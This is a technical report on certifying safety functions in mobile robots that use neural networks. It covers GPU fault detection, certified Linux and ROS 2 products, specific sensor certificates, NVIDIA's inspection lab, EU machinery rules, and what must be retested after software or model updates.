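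Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults into the instructions of a GPU running six language models. The severity of the effects depended on the model's size, its architecture and the difficulty of the task. A builder should therefore test a language model, or a vision-language-action model based on one, directly rather than reuse a figure from an image detector.

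### Catching wrong results

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. The common version repairs one flipped bit and detects two. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) applies this to network parameters and sets any parameter that can't be repaired to zero, since a missing parameter usually does less harm than a huge one. But error-correcting memory doesn't catch calculation errors the GPU makes before storing a result. Tung and colleagues' simulated GPU had error-correcting memory, and the silent errors still occurred.

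Repeating the calculation covers the logic as well. Running it twice and comparing the results detects an error, and running it three times and taking a majority vote corrects one, but this doubles or triples the computation. If both runs use the same damaged part of the GPU, however, they may give the same wrong answer. To catch permanent faults, the builder needs to do the second run on another GPU, or at least on different parts of the same one.

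A cheaper method adds a checksum to each matrix multiplication. Suppose the network multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the inputs 5 and 6. The results are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The program can get the same total from the column sums of the matrix, 4 and 6:

4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56

If a flipped bit turns 39 into 47, the results add up to 64 instead of 56, and the program detects the error. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, the check increases the number of multiplications by about 0.1%.

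The two totals must match exactly for integers, but rounding makes them differ slightly for floating-point numbers, so the program needs a tolerance. *V-ABFT* sets it to catch large exponent errors and ignore small ones. A simple checksum also misses errors that cancel out, such as one result 8 too high and another 8 too low. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* tested a more elaborate check on real GPU hardware. This check repaired 59 injected faults exactly and recalculated one more. A competing check missed all ten errors in a test that confined them to a single row. Sixty successes are too few to support a claim of high diagnostic coverage, since by the 3/n rule the check could still miss up to 5% of such faults.

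A builder can also feed the detector a stored test image with a known answer. This is one of the better ways to find permanent faults, but it leaves less time for processing real images. At 20 frames per second, a test every 200 milliseconds uses one frame in four, and at full speed the robot travels 30 centimetres between tests. Testing once a second uses one frame in 20, but the robot then travels 1.5 metres between tests.

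Certified inference engines, which are programs that run trained networks, address the software side. They typically reserve all their memory at the start, calculate in a fixed order, and support only a limited set of operations. The certificate supports the claim that the computer calculates what the network file prescribes, but it does not cover whether the network finds people.

Some chips also contain a separate safety processor. NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for cars and robots, has a "functional safety island" whose processor cores work in lockstep, meaning that two cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. The GPU can run the detector while the island checks that results arrive on time, that checksums are correct and that the test images give the expected answers. If a check fails, the island triggers the stop. However, the island and the GPU share a piece of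 silicon, so the builder has to examine whether a single cause, such as overheating, could make both fail.

### Why Linux resists the usual evidence

The Linux source code has grown to about 40 million lines. Most of them support hardware that a given robot doesn't have, but suppose the robot still needs two million. Hauke and colleagues cite two errors per 1,000 lines for well-written code, which would mean 4,000 errors. Nobody could realistically write a detailed specification for that much existing code and trace every line to it.

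The code also changes quickly. A new version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, appears every nine or ten weeks, usually with more than 10,000 changes. Thousands of people contribute, many of them for employers with no interest in safety functions. A builder who spends two years assessing one version will finish with software that is a dozen versions old. Keeping it means missing improvements and transferring security fixes by hand.

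Open development does leave useful evidence, because every change is public, maintainers review it, and anyone can repeat the tests. *SIL2LinuxMP*, a project of the Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), tried to build a safety argument from this record. According to OSADL, the argument would rest largely on "compliant non-compliant development", which means using route 3 to show that a process achieved the standard's aims without having followed it. In *SIL2LinuxMP*, Mc Guire proposed requirements based on a subset of POSIX, a published standard for how programs use an operating system. The project would use existing test suites and data from OSADL's long-running test machines to show that Linux met them. It would also compare the kernel's coding rules, patch checklists and maintainer roles with the standard's requirements to find gaps.

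The SIL2LinuxMP project ended without a certified Linux. In 2019, the Linux Foundation started ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), which builds on that project's work. ELISA develops shared methods, example analyses and tools, but it does not certify Linux. Companies that use its results must still make a safety case for their own systems.

### What the Linux certificates cover

Commercial suppliers have gone further by taking responsibility for a particular version. Red Hat, which sells a widely used Linux for business computers, began with one component of its In-Vehicle Operating System, the Linux mathematics library. exida's *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification* (2024) announced an ASIL B certificate for that library alone. In January 2025, Red Hat received another certificate, this one for what exida called "mixed criticality",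 the ability to run safety programs and other programs side by side. Red Hat attributes that result to evidence of freedom from interference across the system's layers and to a new approach for existing complex open-source code.

The operating system itself was certified in May 2025 as a "safety element out of context", according to *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System* (Murrali, 2025). This means Red Hat developed it without a particular vehicle in mind and made assumptions about the hardware, the applications and how they would use the system. Whoever builds it into a car has to confirm that those assumptions hold. Red Hat also quotes a director at exida confirming that the first release meets exida's requirements for ASIL B.

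Codethink, a British software company, is aiming for a higher safety level with CTRL OS, its own Linux-based system. exida's *Codethink Announces World's First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025) describes the assessment as validating the safety argument for systems up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. In the assessment report, *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025), exida found only that Codethink's process met the relevant SIL 3 requirements. Codethink still had to complete that process and submit the system for a final assessment.

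The planned safety claim covers only four features: scheduling critical programs in real time, detecting when they use too much processor time, detecting missed deadlines, and terminating programs. It does not cover memory protection between programs. In the warehouse robot, CTRL OS could terminate the detector if it ran late, but another device would have to stop the motors. The modification procedure that exida reviewed did not cover hardware, and the assessment examined a snapshot of the documentation, so no software version was relevant.

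Some of the evidence that exida accepted departs from the usual V-model. Codethink replaces the V with a continuous cycle in which every change must pass automatic tests and a review. It keeps the original Linux developers' coding rules. The kernel uses a meaningful subset of C, but glibc, the library through which programs call the kernel, does not. Codethink argues that glibc's specification has hardly changed since the 1980s. A separate safety monitor, written in Rust, watches the scheduler.

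| Product | Result | What it covers | What remains for a robot builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat mathematics library | ASIL B, June 2024 | one library | everything else in the operating system |
| Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System | ASIL B, May 2025 | first release, out of context | checking the assumptions and meeting machinery standards |
| Codethink CTRL OS | baseline assessment for SIL 3, April 2025 | development process and safety plan | a final assessment of a specific version on specific hardware |

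None of these results establishes a performance level for the warehouse robot, and a builder would need the supplier's safety manual to see which functions a certificate supports. The certificates are still an advance on SIL2LinuxMP, because a builder can now buy some of the evidence instead of producing all of it.

### ROS 2 and the late stop message

A ROS 2 application consists of nodes, each of which does one job, such as reading the camera, detecting people or planning a route. A node publishes messages on a named topic, and any node that subscribes to the topic receives them. Most ROS 2 systems use the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial messaging standard, to find nodes automatically and deliver their messages. Developers can choose, for example, whether DDS resends lost messages and how soon it reports late ones.

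When a message arrives, a function in the receiving node, called a callback, processes it. The executor selects which callback runs next. In its basic form, it collects the waiting messages, runs their callbacks one after another, and checks for new messages only when all of those callbacks have finished. It does not interrupt a callback that has started.

Suppose one executor handles camera images, which take 60 milliseconds each, map updates, which take 80, and stop requests, which take 2. A stop request arrives just after the executor has collected an image and a map update. The executor spends 140 milliseconds processing those two before it checks for new work. By then another image and map update are waiting, and if the programmer registered the stop callback last, the executor processes them first, which takes another 140 milliseconds. The stop request can therefore take up to 282 milliseconds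 to complete, during which a robot at full speed travels 42 centimetres.

Giving this program a higher priority in Linux would not shorten the delay, because all three callbacks wait in the same queue. Casini, Blaß and colleagues worked out the executor's rules and derived upper limits on the response times of callback chains from sensor to output in *Response-Time Analysis of ROS 2 Processing Chains Under Reservation-Based Scheduling* (2019). Choi, Xiang and Kim changed the executor in *PiCAS* (2021) so that callbacks in important chains run first. Without altering ROS 2, a developer can remove the wait behind the images and maps by giving the stop callback its own high-priority executor.

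Such limits are valid only if developers know the longest time each callback can take and how long the layers beneath ROS 2 can delay it. A callback that waits for a GPU may have no known maximum duration. DDS adds its own queues and background tasks, and Linux may interrupt both those tasks and the callbacks. ROS 2 programs also often request memory while they run, but the 61508 Association expects developers to limit this, for example by allowing it only at start-up. Open-source ROS 2 is much smaller than Linux but has the same problem with its development history.

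Apex.AI deals with this by selling a derivative of ROS 2 for safety use. Its developers kept much of the programming interface but reworked the code to avoid unpredictable delays and memory allocation at runtime. In 2021, TÜV Nord certified the product, then called Apex.OS and now Apex.Grace, to ISO 26262 up to ASIL D as a safety element out of context. A builder can therefore develop with familiar ROS 2 methods and use a certified framework in the finished machine. The certificate doesn't cover the many free ROS packages for navigation and grasping, the operating system, the GPU or the builder's own callbacks.

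### Partitions and separate controllers

Builders usually avoid certifying the whole platform. They can instead divide a single computer with a hypervisor, which assigns each operating system its own processor cores, memory and devices. Linux, ROS 2 and the learned policy run in one partition, and a small certified operating system runs the safety software in another, so the safety software keeps working if Linux crashes.

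The hypervisor then becomes part of the safety argument and needs its own evidence. It must also control resources that are harder to divide than memory. Two partitions with separate cores may still compete for the connection to memory, so a burst of camera data in the Linux partition could slow the safety software. Engineers can limit how much data each partition transfers or measure the worst interference they can provoke. Measurement is weaker evidence because they may have missed the worst case. If both partitions need the GPU, its queue has to be managed too.

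The other way is a separate safety controller with its own processor, memory and power supply. Ding and colleagues used one for their humanoid, but the controller's stop command still had to pass through the robot's Linux computer, which is not safety-rated. A wheeled robot doesn't have this problem because its safety controller can cut motor power directly.

For the warehouse robot with a certified scanner, the separate controller is the simpler choice. The computer that runs the learned policy can then use any version of Linux and ROS 2, as long as it cannot prevent the stop.

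If the camera network has to trigger the stop, a separate controller can supervise the GPU computer but cannot replace it. The controller might require a numbered result every 50 milliseconds and stop the robot if none arrives for 100 milliseconds, in which time the robot travels 15 centimetres at full speed. It can also verify checksums and the network's outputs on test images. These checks can detect a crashed program, a frozen image or a damaged GPU, and the builder can count them towards diagnostic coverage. They cannot show that the network missed a real person, so the builder would also need a second sensor or evidence about the network's miss rate.

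## What have certifiers approved so far?

Certifiers have approved several sensors that protect people by measuring distance, including a 3D ultrasonic sensor in June 2026. There is much less evidence that they have approved a neural network for finding people. One manufacturer has announced a SIL 1 certificate for an AI camera, and others sell learned detectors to warn and assist drivers. Headlines use "certified" loosely, so a builder has to read the certificates and manuals to tell these products apart.

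### A certificate line by line

ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, sends out pulses and picks up the echoes with an array of receivers. It calculates an object's distance from the echo delay and its direction from small differences in arrival time between the receivers. It then compares this position with a protective zone and switches off its safety output if the object is inside. Sonair's *ADAR One user manual* describes no trained model in this process, so the rated function appears to contain no learned component.

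exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) contains most of what a builder needs to check:

| Part of the certificate | Entry for ADAR One | Consequence for the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Item | hardware 1.3.5, software 2.0.0 | the robot must carry these versions |
| Standards | IEC 61508:2010, ISO 13849-1:2023, ISO 13849-2:2012, IEC 61496-1:2020 | a later edition may need a new assessment |
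| Level | SIL 2; PL d, category 2 | unsuitable for a PL e function |
| Failure rate | PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | uses 15% of the PL d limit |
| Conditions | safety manual, version 1.1, is mandatory | the site must satisfy them |
| Follow-up | surveillance audit due on 27 January 2027 | check that the certificate is still valid |

The PFH is 150 per billion hours, which is the rate of dangerous faults inside the sensor that its self-tests do not find. It does not include cases where a working sensor gets too weak an echo from someone in a fur coat. Sonair covers that danger through conditions of use. It tested the sensor with corduroy-wrapped cylinders representing people older than 14. The cylinders were 70 millimetres in diameter for legs and 155 for torsos, each with two layers of corduroy. If people on the site may wear fur or similarly soft fabrics, the builder has to run separate tests. The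 permitted temperature range is 0 to 50 °C, so the certificate does not support use in a freezer warehouse.

The manual also specifies a demand rate of four an hour, but the warehouse robot meets ten people an hour. The sensor detects internal faults within a second, which looks fast enough for ten demands an hour under the usual category 2 rule of 100 tests per demand. The builder would still need Sonair to confirm this, because the manual does not cover calculations with other values.

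Range is a tighter limit. At full speed, the robot needs 2.97 metres to stop before it meets someone walking towards it, but the sensor's rated range for legs is at most 2.5 metres. The stopping figure assumes a total reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, with no allowance for measurement error. The robot would therefore have to drive more slowly or brake harder. The sensor's response time also depends on its settings, from 112 milliseconds at best to 539 at the slowest setting in the manual, and the difference adds 1.3 metres to the required separation.

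Assessing the sensor also required some improvisation, because IEC 61496 defines detection in optical terms. *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026) quotes Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, as saying that the company used IEC 62998 to restate the tests for sound. The certificate does not list IEC 62998, so a builder would need the assessment report to examine this reasoning. The scope of BSI's *Safety of machinery. Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons* is deliberately not linked to the sensor types in IEC 61496, yet exida classed ADAR One as type 3, so Sonair and exida presumably had to justify that link themselves.

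### What other documents are worth

A certificate can cover either a named product or only a company's processes. TÜV Rheinland assesses how companies develop AI for vehicles under ISO/PAS 8800, and offers product certification separately. A company could therefore pass the process assessment without having any certified products.

In a concept review, an assessor examines a plan or design before the product is finished, much as exida did for Codethink's Linux-based system. An inspection report records how an item compares with a list of requirements, and a certifier may later use it as evidence. A manufacturer issues its own declaration of conformity. Sonair's chief executive signed the *ADAR One EU Declaration of Conformity* (2026) on 15 June, two weeks before the date on the certificate it cites. The discrepancy is probably clerical, but a buyer should ask about it.

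Press statements need the most caution. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* makes a broader claim than Sonair, which told Wessling that ADAR One was the first ultrasonic sensor to comply with the international standards. Even the narrower claim depends on which standards count, because Pepperl+Fuchs' *Driverless and Safe Through the Logistics Center with Ultrasonic Sensors* describes another ultrasonic system, for automated forklifts, as category 3 and PL d under ISO 13849.

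### Cameras and learned detectors

The German sensor maker SICK sells a 3D safety camera called safeVisionary2, which measures how long its light takes to return from each point. According to Electromag's *SaveVisionary2 safety camera*, it can detect obstacles above a laser scanner's protective field and people who bend or reach over a machine. SICK rates the camera at PL c, one level below the PL d that the warehouse robot's stop function needs. It might still protect the robot's sides and rear, because Pepperl+Fuchs gives PL d as the minimum for a driverless vehicle's forward direction and PL c for the other directions.

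These sensors can detect someone leaning out above a laser scanner's beam without having to identify them as a person, which weakens one reason for using a neural network in the stop function. The builder still has to check the sensors' range and level. A network is still attractive where the safety function must distinguish a hand from a bin.

SICK also makes a learned detector, trained on thousands of examples, which it offers in *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* for warning and assistance on construction machines and similar vehicles. Users can program it to send a stop command, but this does not give it a SIL. Marketing language can obscure this distinction. IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* describes a vehicle with ifm's AI camera as able to "stop reliably", although its title presents the camera as a warning device.

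LUIS has certified its deep-learning camera to GS-Bau-70, a German test specification for construction equipment. This certificate is not a SIL or PL rating, so a builder who needs one would have to ask LUIS for it separately.

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) makes the strongest claim for a learned detector, announcing SIL 1 certification to EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. Invanta's camera sensor uses AI to detect people in a critical zone and then stops the machine. The company calls it the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified anywhere. On the broad reading of its disputed table row, IEC 61508 recommends against AI at every level above SIL 1.

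A reader cannot tell from an announcement whether the rated function includes the network. A certifier could rate the camera's electronics, self-tests and outputs without judging how often the network misses someone. If the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour includes misses, then at ten encounters an hour the network may miss at most one person in a million. By the 3/n rule, Invanta would need about three million encounters without a miss to support that rate by testing alone. A builder should ask for the certificate, the safety manual and the evidence for the miss rate.

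| Product | What supports the claim | Rating or stated use | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR One | exida product certificate | SIL 2, PL d | none described |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | manufacturer's rating | PL c | not needed to measure distance |
| Invanta camera sensor | manufacturer's announcement | SIL 1 | detects people; place in the rated function unclear |
| SICK Visionary AI-Assist | manufacturer's description | warning and assistance | detects people |
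| LUIS EDGE AI camera | manufacturer's statement of certification | GS-Bau-70 | detects objects |

A general web search for learned detectors with safety ratings turns up Invanta's claim, but no detector rated SIL 2 or PL d. Such a detector may still exist, because a general search does not cover the certificate databases of exida and the TÜV companies.

### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory for products that use Halos, its range of safety hardware and software for vehicles and robots. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which assesses inspection bodies, accredited the laboratory in January 2025. In June, ANAB (2025) announced an extension of the accreditation to mobile robots, forklifts and humanoids.

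ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) describes the laboratory's method as document review. For robots, the inspectors check whether a product follows NVIDIA's own guidance, based on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, for using its IGX industrial computers in safety systems. For AI in safety functions, they work from ISO/PAS 8800 and consult TR 5469 for information. NVIDIA expected to add a testing component, but the June 2025 scope does not list one.

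ANAB classes NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab as a "type C (second party)" body. Under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, a type C body may belong to a company that designs or supplies the kind of product it inspects. The lab's inspectors are not independent of NVIDIA, but ANAB is, and ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) presents the accreditation as independent verification of the lab's competence and impartiality.

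An inspection begins with a meeting where the laboratory shares its checklists. Each audit ends with a list of open points, and a report follows when all the audits are complete. NVIDIA also awards a Halos certificate to products that pass. By reviewing documents for the warehouse robot's detector, inspectors could find that its developers never set a limit on missed people, but they could not measure how many people the detector misses.

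NVIDIA calls the company under inspection the "customer" but does not state a fee, so it is unclear who pays. NVIDIA has a commercial interest either way, because the inspected products are built on its platform. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, interprets the programme as an attempt to make certification the way into the robotics market.

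NVIDIA says that TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS and CertX recognise the laboratory as part of their certification process. Automotive World reports that CertX recognises the laboratory's inspection reports. Such recognition could spare manufacturers some repeated paperwork, but it does not oblige a certifier to approve the finished robot.

Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, plans to use the laboratory. USA Automation reports that Agility is building NVIDIA's computer and Halos software into Digit's system for detecting people. Tech Briefs' *NVIDIA Announces Industry's First Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* lists IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 among the standards for the inspection. A third party would then handle final certification. The announcement describes only a plan, but Digit could become an important precedent if the final certificate covers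 learned person detection.

### TÜV SÜD's digital assessment project

On 21 October 2026, TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture presented the Physical AI Safety Suite, a concept that uses NVIDIA technology. It combines AI agents with simulations and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real sites. A Chinese financial news report, 财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026), describes three layers of assessment: the layout of a factory or warehouse, the operation of its robot fleet, and the safety of each robot's work.

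TÜV SÜD expects the digital process to let facilities start production up to 30% earlier, and remains responsible for the independent assessment and certification. The report does not specify which standards TÜV SÜD will apply or who will pay. A digital twin could show early that the robot's protective zone does not fit between the shelves. To assess a camera network, it would have to reproduce glare, shrink-wrap and people realistically enough for the results to hold in the real warehouse.

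### When EU law requires an outside assessor

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The requirement also covers such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. A detector that keeps learning in use clearly falls under this wording, but manufacturers and assessors could disagree about one whose parameters are fixed before delivery.

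### Should certifiers wait for agreed criteria?

To certify ADAR One, Sonair and exida had to develop an argument for an acoustic test, because IEC 61496 had no ready-made one. Sandven told Wessling that Sonair paused all other development for a long time and that the final documentation ran to many thousands of pages. The certification gave both companies experience that a committee could hardly have produced on paper, and gave robot builders another way to detect people above the plane of a laser scanner.

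Learned detectors need the same kind of practice, but the acoustic precedent helps only partly, because no test cylinder can represent everyone a neural network might miss. Fraunhofer IKS's guidance on dependable person detection lists relevant standards for setting safety requirements and collecting data, but only general considerations for evaluating performance. The assessor therefore has to decide how many missed detections are acceptable.

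Stefan Goi of TÜV Rheinland argues that ISO/PAS 8800 makes a structured and traceable assessment of vehicle AI possible for the first time. The document improves how developers present evidence, but it does not set a minimum detection rate. Because manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers, the lack of a shared threshold lets them look for a lenient one, and competitors may then expect the same treatment. TS 22440 may eventually make this harder to do.

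Certifiers can begin now with functions that have an adequate certified back-up, such as slowing the robot before a scanner would need to stop it. They should also require manufacturers to publish the evidence behind each rating, including the postures and clothing tested, the number of independent encounters and the upper limit on the miss rate. Sonair already publishes equivalent evidence for its acoustic sensor, including the two layers of corduroy used in testing. A second assessor could use similar details for a camera network to judge whether the first had required enough evidence.

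## What must be checked again after a fleet software update?

After an update, a builder has to repeat every check whose result the update could have changed. Engineers can usually work out which checks those are for conventional software, and the list may be short, but for a retrained network it includes nearly every test of its behaviour. An operator can send a new version to 1,000 robots overnight, so skipping one necessary check can let the same fault reach all of them.

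### What IEC 61508-3 requires

Clause 7.8 of IEC 61508-3 covers software modification, and it has the same number in the 2025 draft of the third edition. According to The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, the process starts with a written request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. Someone with authority must approve the request before the developers change the software.

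The developers then carry out an impact analysis, a study of how changing one part of a system affects its other parts and other systems. It identifies the changed and affected modules, the documents to revise and the life-cycle phase to which the team must return. The team re-verifies those modules, then either revalidates the complete system or runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything that used to work. The standard's table lists full revalidation and regression testing as alternatives. Under TR 5469, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it, whether full revalidation is needed depends on the impact of the change.

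Suppose a programmer changes the warehouse robot's scanner software so that it needs three successive scans to confirm an obstacle instead of two. At 25 scans a second, the robot reacts 40 milliseconds later and, at full speed, travels six centimetres farther. The team must re-verify the scan counter, the reaction time and the size of the protective zone, but it doesn't have to retest the brakes.

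The list is this short only because the team can trace the counter to everything that depends on it. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues call traceability information and relevant documentation the most important requirements for an impact analysis, and expect the analysis to be extremely difficult and costly without them. They also note that IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis but doesn't explain how to do one. Inadequate impact analysis reports have delayed products by months and even years.

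### Why retraining can break what worked

Retraining may change every parameter in a network, so an engineer can't divide it into changed, affected and untouched modules and has to treat the whole network as changed. Retraining to fix an error in one case can also cause errors in others.

A software update can improve a detector's average score and still make it miss people the old version detected. If the old detector missed 100 of 100,000 people in a test and the new one misses 80, the update may have fixed 60 of the old misses and introduced 40 new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The 40 new misses could all be people in one kind of jacket, so the update could make the robot more dangerous for them.

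Researchers measure the negative flip rate in two ways. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides the number of flips by all test cases, whereas *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the cases the old model got right. For an accurate detector, the two rates are almost equal. For a policy that succeeded at 50 of 100 tasks before the update, ten new failures give a rate of 10% by the first measure and 20% by the second.

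Updates that bring little overall improvement can still change many individual results. In *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, updates with smaller gains tended to cause more negative flips, meaning correct results that became incorrect. The negative flip rate was above 60% in some cases. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) tracked AI agents that operate websites through several rounds of training. Each of the early updates improved 23 to 28 of 150 tasks and worsened 19 to 21. The final update turned 48 bad runs into good ones and 33 good runs into bad ones, a net gain of 15.

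There is similar evidence from simulated driving, which is closer to robotics than the previous examples. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) retrained driving models on situations close to failure. When the situations came from the paper's own search method, the models improved on every test track where they had had any success before retraining. When they came from a competing method, one model got worse on two tracks, and its success rate on one of them fell from 70% to 57%. That model still succeeded every time on the track where it had originally trained, so a regression test there would have missed the decline.

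Even small, targeted changes to a model's parameters need testing. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), language models edited the parameters of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. One edit raised the success rate on reworded instructions from 86.3% to 89.4% over 765 runs. Another, aimed at a different set of language changes, moved the success rate from 60.5% to 59.5% over 200 runs, and the researchers did not keep it.

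Updating one component can also make an unchanged component perform worse. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies driving systems in which a perception network passes lists of numbers to a driving policy. A retrained perception network may describe the same road with different numbers, which the old policy handles incorrectly. The paper adds a small translation layer between the two. In its hardest test, the layer preserved over 91% of the original driving score and took 0.91 hours to adapt, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining. A builder would still have to find out which situations account for the lost score.

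An update can also weaken redundancy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a vehicle that measures distance with both a camera network and a lidar. Retraining may make the camera network better overall but worse in the situations where it previously compensated for the lidar. Tests of the camera network alone would then show an improvement, even though the two sensors together had become less safe.

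*MUSCLE* reduces negative flips with a small add-on network trained for compatibility with the old model, and mostly keeps the gains from the update. But developers cannot reliably predict the remaining flips, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that works for every update. They also cannot rule out flips with a test of ordinary size. If the new detector finds all 100,000 people in a regression test, by the 3/n rule its miss rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, which is 600 times the warehouse robot's limit of one in 20 million.

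### Three updates to the warehouse robot

In a hypothetical version of the robot, a neural network triggers the stop based on camera images and shares a GPU with the learned policy that moves the arm.

| Update | What it affects | What to repeat | Field evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grasping policy, outside the safety function | arm movements, load on the GPU, how often the robot has to stop | tests that the policy cannot block the camera, delay the detector or exceed the arm's limits; the estimate of stops per hour | the detector's miss rate in comparable encounters; failure records for brakes and contactors |
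| Retrained person detector, inside it | every detection, and any monitor or second sensor chosen to complement the old detector | all detection tests, on images not used in training; response time | recorded images, encounter rates, known triggering conditions, hardware failure records |
| New GPU driver, beneath both | timing, rounding and fault handling | comparison of outputs; longest response time; fault-detection tests | the miss rate, if the outputs match; records for brakes and contactors |

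The builder has to show only that the new grasping policy still cannot interfere with the stop, not that it grasps well. But a faster policy can raise the demand rate, just as a poor route planner can. If the robot finishes each pick sooner, it drives more often and meets more people, so the unchanged detector has more chances to miss someone.

More frequent stops also wear out the hardware faster. Assume each stop opens the motor contactors, and a tenth of contactors of this type fail dangerously within 1.3 million operations. ISO 13849 treats that point as the end of a contactor's service life. At ten stops an hour for 20 hours a day, the contactors reach it after about 18 years. If an update doubles the rate to 20 stops an hour, they reach it after about nine. The builder then has to shorten the replacement interval, even though the updated software is outside the safety function.

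The retrained detector takes the most work to check of the three updates. The old version's failure-free hours no longer count in full, but if the operator kept the recordings, engineers can run the new detector on them. The network's limit requires 60 million encounters without a miss. If each encounter has 40 images and each computer processes 20 images a second, 100 computers could replay them all in two weeks. A thousand robots would take 300 days to collect that many new encounters.

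Replay has limits. The team has to leave out images it used for training, and it needs a second sensor or human reviewers to establish who was really there. Images recorded after the old detector triggered a stop show a robot that was already braking, so if the new detector reacts later, engineers have to calculate whether the robot would still have stopped in time.

The driver update changes no parameters, so a version check on the network file would not detect it. Engineers can replay a million recorded images under both drivers. If the outputs match exactly, they have a good argument that the old miss rate still applies. If the scores differ by up to 0.0001, only images that score within 0.0001 of the stopping threshold could have crossed it, and engineers can examine those one by one. They must also measure response times again with the policy running, since the new driver may schedule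 the two networks differently. Myklebust and colleagues remind developers that doing nothing also carries risks, and an old driver may contain a known security flaw.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

If a detector needs new training images every month, a full assessment each time will be too slow. TR 5469 suggests that developers plan for foreseeable changes from the start and define a "model change protocol" that sets out how they will handle them. Possible triggers include planned updates, anomalies in the field and changing demands on the system. The advice appears in the annex for class I elements, but the builder of a class II detector can use it too.

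Medical device regulation offers a precedent for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as each one stays within the plan and passes its tests.

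A plan for the warehouse robot might allow the maker to retrain the detector on new work clothes if the network design, camera and speed limit stay the same. It would set a maximum miss rate for each known triggering condition and require a review of every negative flip. The plan would not cover a new camera or a higher speed limit, so either change would need a fresh assessment.

The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck, a team that tries ten of them has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Developers therefore need fresh test images from time to time and a record of every candidate they rejected. An assessor who approves the plan is relying on the test to catch bad versions, so the assessor should examine the test at least as closely as the first detector.

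A machine builder has no equivalent of the FDA's authorisation. The certificate itself would have to refer to the plan, because a certificate that names one software version, like the one for the ultrasonic sensor ADAR One, does not cover the next version.

### What carmakers must do, and what Waymo did

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires carmakers in the countries that apply it to have an approved management system for software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, check compatibility and assess whether the update affects safety or anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it affects the approval, the manufacturer must contact the approval authority. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. ISO 24089, published in 2023, describes the engineering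 work in more detail, from building an update package to deploying it across a fleet. Neither document specifies how well a retrained network must perform.

An update has to fix systematic failures, such as the one that led the robotaxi company Waymo to issue a recall. On 11 December 2023, one of its driverless cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to the company's public account, the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because its orientation did not match the tow truck's. Because the failure was systematic, the second car repeated the first one's mistake.

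Waymo began installing corrected software on 20 December and finished on 12 January, so the fleet contained both old and new versions for more than three weeks. In February 2024 it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The company said it had tested and validated the new software, but its public account includes no test results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many towing situations the company tried or whether it looked for new errors elsewhere.

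### Releasing a new version in stages

The safest first step is shadow running, in which the new detector processes live images alongside the old one without controlling the robot, and engineers examine every disagreement. This works less well for a policy, because its movements would change what the camera sees next. Engineers can see the first action the policy would have taken, but not what would have happened afterward.

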